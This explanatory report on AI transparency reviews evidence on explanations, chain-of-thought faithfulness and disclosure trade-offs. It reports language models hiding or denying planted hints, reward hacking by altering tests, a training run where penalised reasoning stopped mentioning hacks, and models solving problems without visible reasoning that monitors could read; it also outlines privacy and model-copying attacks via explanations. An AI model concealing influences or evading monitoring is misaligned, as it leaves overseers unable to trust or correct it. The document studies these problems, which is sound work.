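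Explanations can work well in some conditions even when their average effect is near zero. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the two main ways to reduce over-reliance are to make people consider the evidence for themselves and to help them understand the system and its reliability. The third apartment experiment resembles the first approach, because people who had already estimated the prices were not misled by the visible model.

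The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. In its maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. This supports Fok and Weld's view of explanations as a means of checking. It also suggests why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance, since answers are hard to check in many decisions, such as those about loans.

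Explanations may also help by showing where the system's reasoning differs from the user's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes research in which people made better decisions about what to delegate when explanations made these differences clear. For example, if a loan officer sees that the model gave great weight to a missing current account, but knows that the applicant has just moved from abroad, the officer has a reason to overrule the model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations had a small benefit and did not measurably reduce people's ability to overrule bad advice.

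Feedback could matter more than the design of the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI systems. It compared each combination of person and system with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse, by 0.31 standard deviations, when people received explanations but never learned the right answers. When they received feedback as well as explanations, it did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included no benefit.

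This result is promising but weak. Only 24 of the effects that Berger and colleagues analysed came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The negative figure also doesn't show that explanations did harm, because a person who sometimes overrules a more accurate system will do worse than that system with or without an explanation. Still, the pattern fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people needed feedback to recognise a bad assistant. People may learn from feedback which of a system's stated reasons tend to go with mistakes.

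Loan officers get such feedback late and only about the loans they approve. The applicant is in some ways better placed, because she can check a counterfactual explanation herself. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a 24-month loan, she can apply for one and see whether it does, provided that neither the model nor her finances have changed. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that most work on AI explanations has no connection with people's ability to change anything, but this explanation tells the applicant what she could change. Haag's finding that counterfactual explanations add nothing does not count against this use, because it comes from people who were judging cases with an AI system's advice. None of these experiments tested whether rejected applicants who receive such explanations go on to get more loans, or loans that suit them better.

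## Whether a language model's account of its own reasoning can be relied on

Feature-importance charts and counterfactual explanations come from calculations on a model, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them. In a chat assistant, the language model that generates an answer also generates the reasons given for it, and sometimes a statement of confidence. The argument for transparency depends on disclosures being true, and it is hard to tell whether these reasons and confidence statements are true.

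### Faithful and plausible accounts

Suppose the man with the mole sends a chat assistant a photograph of it and adds that he thinks it's probably nothing. The assistant replies that the mole looks harmless because its edges are regular and its colour is even. Both statements may be true. But if the assistant would have told him to see a doctor had he sent only the photograph, then his remark changed the answer, and the reply doesn't mention it.

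An account is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The reply about edges and colour is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful reply would have explained that the answer depended on his remark. He would have found that much less convincing but more useful, because he would have known to disregard the answer.

He can't detect the problem by reading the reply more carefully. He could start a new conversation, send the photograph without the remark and see whether the answer changes. (He should do this several times, since a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next.)

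There is no strong reason to expect a language model's account of its own reasoning to be faithful by default. The model learns to write explanations from text in which people explain things and from ratings of its answers. Neither includes a check of the explanation against the computation that led to the answer.

The bank can check the reasons given in the loan applicant's refusal letter by rerunning the separate credit model that produced the score, because the language model only wrote the letter. If a language model also made the decision, those reasons would be much harder to check. They might also fall short of EU law, since the EU's highest court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied.

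### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by creating an influence that they know about:

1. They ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of these cases mention the hint's influence in the written reasoning.

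If a hint changes 150 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 60 of them, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old, on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. The prompts contained hints, such as a remark from the user suggesting an answer or a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. These hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

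Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. Anthropic also trained models in settings where following a hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint almost always, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

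Some models deny that they were given a hint, rather than just failing to mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model's reasoning stated that the question contained no hints, although a hint had changed the answer.

The test can also understate how faithfully a model reports its reasoning. On a question with four options, an unsure model may choose the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to report. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

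### What models left out in 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases that Young could score. Another language model strictly judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more likely to acknowledge it.

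These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but that may not mean models have improved. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's standard was probably looser, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

The method of scoring matters a great deal. Young scored the same cases a second way, first searching the reasoning for words such as "professor" and then having a panel of three models judge the cases where the search found nothing:

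| Hint | Strict judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

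The professor's opinion ranks second from bottom by one method and top by the other. A model can mention in its reasoning that a professor favours an answer, then argue for that answer on other grounds, as though the opinion had played no part. A word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the reasoning would still mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose the answer.

For this reason, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They counted reasoning as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Their questions had no single right answer. One asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received clues to the user's politics. The clues were either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which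 the model had to infer the preference. The model received them either in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if an assistant searched someone's inbox.

All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably help.

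In some cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the user's preference, the preference may not have influenced the answer, because a model can agree with the user by coincidence. Between 43% and 58% of the answers in each condition matched the user's preference. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue. The pattern is still worrying for assistants that can read a person's files, because the influences that users are least likely to think of are also the least likely to appear in the reasoning.

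Models also give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the model's answer. Models trained to reason did this less than others, but they still did it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds a subtler case, in which the reasoning gives no false cause but leaves out so much that nobody could predict the model's action from it.

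Most users never see the full reasoning, because chat services often hide it or show only a summary. Young used a simple word search to compare the reasoning with the final answer in each response, and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of responses but the final answer did in only about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but many of the final answers may have been too short to explain anything, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer. Either way, a user who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

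### Incomplete accounts as evidence

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. A few paragraphs can't list everything that affected a computation over billions of numbers, and people leave out most of the causes too when they explain their own decisions. The hint may also have affected the answer by influencing the reasoning. For example, it might lead a model to examine option C first, find a real argument for it and stop there. The argument would then have helped produce the answer, though the model wouldn't mention the hint.

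*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates these cases by whether information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. In the clearest failures, a hint in the prompt changes the answer but leaves the reasoning nearly unchanged, so the hint can't have influenced the answer through that reasoning.

It is harder for a model to bypass its written reasoning when a task requires many steps. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model of the usual design has to pass long chains of reasoning through the text it writes, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication. Earlier work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Many hint tests use questions that a model could answer without writing anything, and the hint makes them easier still.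 These tests may therefore exaggerate how much a model would leave out of its written reasoning while planning, say, to break into a computer system.

The objection is a good one, but how reassuring it is depends on who is reading. Suppose 1,000 people mention their own opinion when they ask an assistant a question, and the opinion sways 300 of the answers. If the assistant acknowledges this in its reasoning in 25% of those 300 cases, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an auditor who reads all 1,000 accounts will find 75 acknowledgements. That is enough to discover the fault, although the auditor would underestimate how common it is.

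A single user learns much less from an account. Of the 925 accounts that don't mention the user's opinion, 225 come with answers that the opinion swayed, so if he gets one of the 925, the chance that his answer was swayed falls only from 30% to 24%. If accounts mentioned the opinion in 90% of the cases where it swayed the answer, the chance would fall to about 4%, which would be useful, but he has no way of knowing which rate applies to his question.

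Developers, auditors and accident investigators can learn a lot from incomplete accounts because they read many of them, can compare them with what the model did, and can rerun a case with one detail changed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that monitoring a model's written reasoning is not robust in general, but argues that it can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.

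Like other explanations, a model's account of its reasoning is most useful when users can check the stated reasons. A doctor who reads that a mole has regular edges can look at the edges, so it hardly matters to her whether that observation produced the model's answer. The loan applicant needs a faithful account because she wants to know what the decision depended on and can't check that herself.

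### A penalty that removed the admissions

Reading a model's reasoning helps people find faults only as long as the reasoning mentions them, and training can change whether it does. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as altering the tests that check its program. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the reasoning describes the shortcut, a developer may be tempted to penalise such reasoning.

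Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The training run was a small one that did not feed into any released model, according to the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of the run:

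- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking much less than it was. Suppose it hacked 100 times at the start, and that the number of hacks rose in line with the features of its solutions, to 126 at the end. About 11 hacks would have gone unmentioned in the reasoning at the start and about 46 at the end, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80.

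Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the other one. But this is one small run and one comparison, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to other models.

Penalising a model when its reasoning reveals a fault can remove the evidence without correcting the fault. O'Neill similarly warned that publicity can make institutions evasive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else being equal, developers not train reasoning to "look nice". It also recommends that they test how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing and report the results in model cards.

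Following this advice would protect the reasoning but not the final answer. Developers train models to give answers that please readers, and an answer that admits to a guess or a shortcut is likely to please them less. This is another reason for users to trust an assistant's explanation of itself less than developers can trust its hidden reasoning.

Even without a penalty, the reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined several stages of training and found that models which predict text better can also do more without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*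 (2026) likewise reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can do this with mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. The argument that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks therefore now applies to fewer tasks.

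### How sure an answer sounds

A user who can't rely on an assistant's stated reasons might still be able to rely on its expressions of doubt. An assistant can write "I'm not sure" in some answers and not in others, whereas a fixed disclaimer appears with all of them. If the answers that expressed doubt were the ones most likely to be wrong, users would know which to check.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and those probabilities can be a reasonable guide to whether it is right. Earlier research that Young reviews also found that models can predict fairly well whether they will answer a question correctly. But a reader sees only the words of the answer, which may sound equally confident whether the probability is 55% or 95%.

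*What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compares people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal confidence. Participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their confidence was generally too high, which the researchers call the calibration gap. Their estimates were also worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers call the discrimination gap.

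Suppose a model gives two answers and accurately puts the probability that each is correct at 55% and 95%. If a reader puts both at 80%, she overestimates the first by 25 points and underestimates the second by 15. Her average is only five points too high, but she can't tell which answer to check.

Longer explanations made people too confident, as described earlier. However, when Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, people's estimates followed the wording. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

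Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions than these did, so the size of the gaps has probably changed. But the effect of length and wording depends on readers, and there is less reason to expect readers to have changed.

The researchers arranged the match that produced the improvement. In ordinary use, nothing guarantees that "I'm not sure" corresponds to a low probability. Like a model's other accounts of itself, the phrase can be plausible without being faithful. A model might hedge every medical answer, even those that are almost certainly right, because its developer rewarded caution there. It might also drop its hedges if people rated confident-sounding answers more highly, without becoming more accurate.

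Developers can test whether an assistant's expressed doubt matches its accuracy more easily than they can test whether its stated reasons reflect how it reached an answer. They can collect a few thousand answers to questions with known solutions, sort them by how much doubt the wording expresses, and count how many in each group are right. If the assistant is right 90% of the time when it sounds sure and 88% of the time when it hedges, the hedges are nearly useless. A user can't run this test on a single answer, so users depend on the developer to run it and publish the result.

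He would also need to act sensibly on the doubt. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked people for estimates rather than decisions. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting a model's uncertain words seemed to make people less likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

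## Where transparency conflicts with other goals

Even a true disclosure that people understand and use well may do damage elsewhere. An explanation that helps a loan applicant might also reveal information about the bank's past borrowers or let a competitor copy the model. Some critics also argue that openness makes models less accurate or experts worse at their work. The evidence is stronger for some of these conflicts than for others, and several depend on details that the bank can change.

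### Explanations that expose past borrowers

When a bank fits a model to the records of past borrowers, an explanation of the model's output can reveal information about those records. In the simplest attack, membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a lender trained a model on clients of a debt-counselling service, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the data also learns that he had trouble with debt.

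Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study at length whether explanations help an attacker work out who was in a model's training data. Many of the explanations they tested rely on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes very slightly. Training pushes a model towards firm answers on its training examples, so a slight change often makes little difference for someone in the data, but it can make a large difference for someone outside the data who is close to the border between approval and refusal. An attacker who sees an explanation full of values near zero therefore has some reason to guess that the person was in the data. Shokri and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount of information in this way, while explanations built by altering the inputs and observing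 the output leaked less.

Other researchers have since found more attacks, which *DeepLeak* (2026) reviews. Attackers have used explanations to infer a person's race or gender, reconstruct faces, and recover private inputs from Shapley values, the quantities behind the SHAP charts described earlier. There are known attacks on both the feature-importance chart and the counterfactual explanation that the bank might send its applicant.

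An attack can do clearly better than chance and still reveal little about any one person. Suppose it flags 60% of the people who were in the training data and 40% of those who were not. If the attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that a particular man was in the data, a flag raises that only to about 1.5%. Such rates are averages, though, and some people can be at greater risk. An early version of Shokri and colleagues' paper indicated that minorities and unusual cases were more exposed than the majority, presumably because the training data contained fewer examples similar to theirs.

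The attacker must also submit another person's record and get an explanation back. An applicant who receives one letter about her own loan can't do that, and a bank that checks identities can stop most people from trying. The risk is much greater when a company offers explanations to anyone through a public website.

Where the risk is real, developers can add carefully measured random noise, a method known as differential privacy. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what comes out. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that differ by one person, and *M* is the noisy procedure, then for every set of possible results *S*:

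$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a 1% suspicion could rise to no more than about 1.1%. But the noise can make the explanation less accurate. The bank's model would approve the applicant for 24 months but not for much longer, and if noise changed the advice to "27 months", she would apply again and be rejected. *DeepLeak* describes a method designed to give accurate explanations with very little loss of privacy, which suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. A developer still has to accept some loss, and it affects the people who rely on the explanation.

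### Copying a model from its explanations

A competitor could use the same explanations to rebuild the bank's model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows in theory and in experiments that someone can quickly reconstruct a model from its gradients.

Explaining a credit score can reveal the bank's scoring formula to a competitor. Suppose a bank calculates risk as 20 points, plus 1 for each month of the loan, minus 4 for each €1,000 in the applicant's account. A rival's employee applies for a 48-month loan with €2,000 in the account and gets a score of 60. If the explanation states that each month adds 1 point and each €1,000 removes 4, the rival can work out the missing 20 and complete the formula. From scores alone, it would have needed three applications. For a scorecard with 50 factors, it would need 51 applications without explanations,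 but still only one with them.

Milli and colleagues extended this to a small neural network in which each unit is either on or off. Whenever a change in the input switches one unit on, the gradient jumps by an amount that depends only on that unit's weights. A copier who finds the jump learns all of that unit's weights at once, up to their overall scale, however many inputs there are. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, reports that for a network with *h* such units and *d* inputs, the number of gradient queries grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, while a copier who sees only the outputs needs a number that grows with *d* times *h*.

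In an experiment on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a copy of the network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only an answer. For two larger image networks, copying with gradients took roughly a tenth as many queries to reach a lower accuracy target.

These figures also show the limits of the objection. The copier succeeded without explanations, only more slowly, so a company that lets outsiders query its model without limit risks being copied whether or not it explains anything. Banks also don't send their customers gradients. A list of principal reasons contains far less information, and a counterfactual reveals one point near the border between approval and refusal. Researchers have built copying attacks from counterfactuals, but these attacks need many of them, and a lender can notice when one person applies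 500 times. Since the ruling on the Austrian phone customer, EU law treats secrecy as something to weigh in each case, not as a general excuse.

The scorecard is the easiest model for an applicant to follow, but also the easiest for a rival to steal. A lender that has spent money on finding a good scorecard therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a model that nobody can read.

### Gaming the score

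Lenders often give a different reason for keeping quiet, which is that applicants who know the rule will game it. Gaming means changing what the model measures without changing what the bank cares about, namely whether the borrower will repay. Not every response to a disclosed rule is gaming. The loan applicant could raise her score in several ways:

| What she does | Her score | Her real chance of repaying |
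|---|---|---|
| Saves €3,000 over a year | Improves | Improves, because she has a reserve |
| Borrows €3,000 from her brother for a week | Improves | Stays the same |
| Takes 24 months and can afford the payments | Improves | Probably improves |
| Takes 24 months and can't afford the payments | Improves | Gets worse |

The last row follows directly from advice that the bank might give her. If she borrows €6,000, she pays €125 a month over 48 months, or €250 a month over 24, before interest. The model learned from people who chose the length of their loans without knowing that it affected approval. People who chose 24 months could often manage the higher payments, so a short loan was a sign of a comfortable budget. Once the bank tells everyone that short loans get approved, people on tight budgets will ask for them too, and the sign will become less reliable. The counterfactual explanation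 is true of the model but may still be bad advice for her.

Gaming can be expensive for the bank. In the earlier table of 1,000 applicants, the bank approved 680, of whom 40 would default, or about 6%. Half of the 320 refused applicants would have defaulted. If 100 of the refused applicants learned that their balance counted against them, borrowed money from relatives for a week and were approved, the bank would have 90 defaults among 780 loans, or about 12%. If the same 100 people had instead saved the money, and this had halved their default rate, the figure would be about 8%.

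In an earlier paper, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg found that gaming is possible in fewer situations than companies claim. They ask how closely a measure is tied to what matters, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it would lead to wrong decisions. A balance on the day of application is vulnerable on all three counts. A record of missed payments is closely tied to repayment and nobody can go back and change it, so the bank could disclose that missed payments count without any fear of gaming. It could also replace the balance on one day with the average over a year, which is much harder to fake.

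American credit scoring has long been partly transparent. Fair Isaac, the company behind the best-known American credit score, publishes the rough weight of each group of factors, such as 35% for payment history. People have gamed the score. In the 2000s, people with poor credit paid firms to add them to a stranger's credit card account, so that the stranger's good record would count as theirs. Fair Isaac changed its formula to reduce the effect but kept publishing the factors, and lenders kept using the score.

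Keeping lending criteria secret protects a lender less than it seems to. Applicants with a broker or a friend at the bank learn the criteria anyway, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Secrecy is much easier to justify in fraud detection, because thieves are the people most eager to learn which card payments trigger an alarm, and honest customers lose little by not knowing.

### Whether understandable models are less accurate

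In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the OECD's concern that explanations may reduce accuracy, at least for a large class of decisions. She wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use models that people can understand without a separate explanation, because an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model.

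Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three short rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. She also argues more generally that for many datasets, many different models fit about equally well, and if that collection is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. This makes her view plausible but doesn't prove it for any particular dataset, and finding the simple model can take a lot of work.

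Later tests have mostly supported her on data that fits in a table, such as loan records. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model draws a separate curve for each fact about a person and adds up the results, so anyone can see what each fact contributed.

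An additive model misses interactions between factors, as the invented credit model from earlier shows. The average risk was 30%. The long loan alone added 22 points and the low balance alone added 12, but together they added 40 because each made the other worse. A model that added the separate effects would put the applicant's risk at 64% instead of 70%. The bank's threshold is 25%, so it would refuse her either way. Only applicants near the threshold would get a different decision.

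A simple model may be worth using even when it is slightly less accurate. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 79% means ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. If loan officers and applicants can catch more than ten mistakes because they can follow the model, the bank will make fewer mistakes overall. It isn't certain that they would. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) also found no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in two public-policy datasets, but the supposedly interpretable models were not always easier for people to understand. That fits the apartment experiments, in which people who could see all eight factors of a model were no better at predicting its output.

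Rudin's argument has been of little use for text models. No one has built an intelligible model that can do what a large language model does, so developers of chat assistants have to choose between capability and intelligibility. A bank that scores loans usually doesn't face this choice. If it tells applicants that accuracy forced it to use an opaque model, it should be able to show them how that model compares with an intelligible one.

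### A penalty for admitting the use of AI

Transparency can also reduce trust in the people who practise it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations that did or didn't disclose their use of AI. The cases included professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Rewording the disclosure did not eliminate the loss of trust, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology, but it did not disappear.

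Schilke and Reimann explain the result in terms of legitimacy. People expect professors to grade in certain ways, and they see the use of AI as a departure from those expectations, regardless of the quality of the grades.

The loss of trust was larger when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it. That gives people some reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely. If, to use invented figures, admitting AI use lowers trust by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 24, a professor who cares only about trust keeps more of it on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. For a paragraph of feedback on an essay, the chance is probably far lower. Readers then end up trusting people who hide their use of AI more than people who admit it.

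The loss of trust may be partly deserved. A student has reason to care that software graded her essay, and if the software grades badly, she ought to trust the grade less. But the statement "I used AI" gives no information about quality, so it lowers trust in a professor who checked every grade as well as in one who checked none. A more specific disclosure, such as that the professor read every essay and used software only to draft comments, could help students tell the two apart, though Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that it would probably not prevent the loss of trust entirely. A law requiring everyone to disclose removes the advantage of keeping quiet if someone enforces it. The loss of trust may also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, since it depends on how people expect others to work.

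### Experts who must satisfy outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a more fundamental objection in *Transparency is Surveillance*. It concerns human experts, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts act partly on reasons that outsiders can't follow, because following them takes years of training or close acquaintance with a community.
2. Transparency requires experts to justify their decisions to outsiders.
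3. Outsiders will accept only reasons that they can follow.
4. Experts must therefore either give reasons that are not their real ones, or act only on reasons that outsiders would accept.

When experts must justify their decisions to the public, they may give false reasons, which deceives the public, or limit themselves to reasons the public will accept, which deprives it of their expertise. O'Neill had warned about the deception. Nguyen adds that sincere, well-meaning experts may change what they do and come to care about whatever they can easily justify.

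A loan officer might doubt a model's approvals of seasonal workers because she has noticed something in how certain applicants describe their contracts, though she couldn't put it into a rule. If the bank requires a written reason from a standard list each time she overrules the score, she may stop overruling it, which will make her decisions worse even though her file looks better.

Public report cards for heart surgeons are some of the best evidence that this happens. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing patient death rates for surgeons and hospitals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) compared Medicare patients there with patients in other states. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led doctors and hospitals to avoid the most severely ill. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially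 among the sickest. A surgeon may have excellent reasons to operate on a patient who will probably die anyway, but a death rate doesn't record those reasons. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on research which holds that transparency generally changes organisations as well as revealing them. Similarly, the language model stopped mentioning its shortcuts once training penalised it for doing so.

A loan officer's feeling about seasonal workers may be a skill learned from experience or a prejudice against foreigners, and outsiders can't tell which. Nguyen therefore doesn't conclude that experts should be left alone. Transparency is a good way to catch corruption and bias, but it sacrifices some expertise, so how much to demand depends on whether a profession has more expertise or more corruption and bias. A lender with a history of discrimination should probably be more transparent, even if it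 loses some expertise.

The dilemma is also less severe if experts justify their decisions to other experts. A second loan officer with 20 years' experience might recognise what the first one noticed, and might also be able to tell if the first one was making an excuse.

### Different information for different audiences

That reply applies to more than expert judgement. An explanation helps someone extract private data or copy a model only if it reaches the wrong person, and showing a fraud detector's rules to an inspector does no harm. The usual proposal is therefore to give different audiences different information. The bank would tell the applicant its reasons and what would change the decision, tell its loan officers where the model tends to fail, publish its error rates, and show the formula and the underlying records only to an auditor who promises to keep them secret.

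In late 2026 two of the largest AI companies began to try this on a large scale. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information and give the public their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto their reports.

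OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These agreements go further than those in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, under which outside teams mainly tested early versions of a model before its release.

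### What the evaluators found

Access of this kind has already given the public information it would not otherwise have. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers worked under older, stricter terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

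Anyone who had read only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring. METR's remark lets readers know that they should lower their opinion of it, but they can't tell by how much because they still can't see the examples.

In a second case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true in the same way as the bank's 80%.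 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### When the company holds the pen

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

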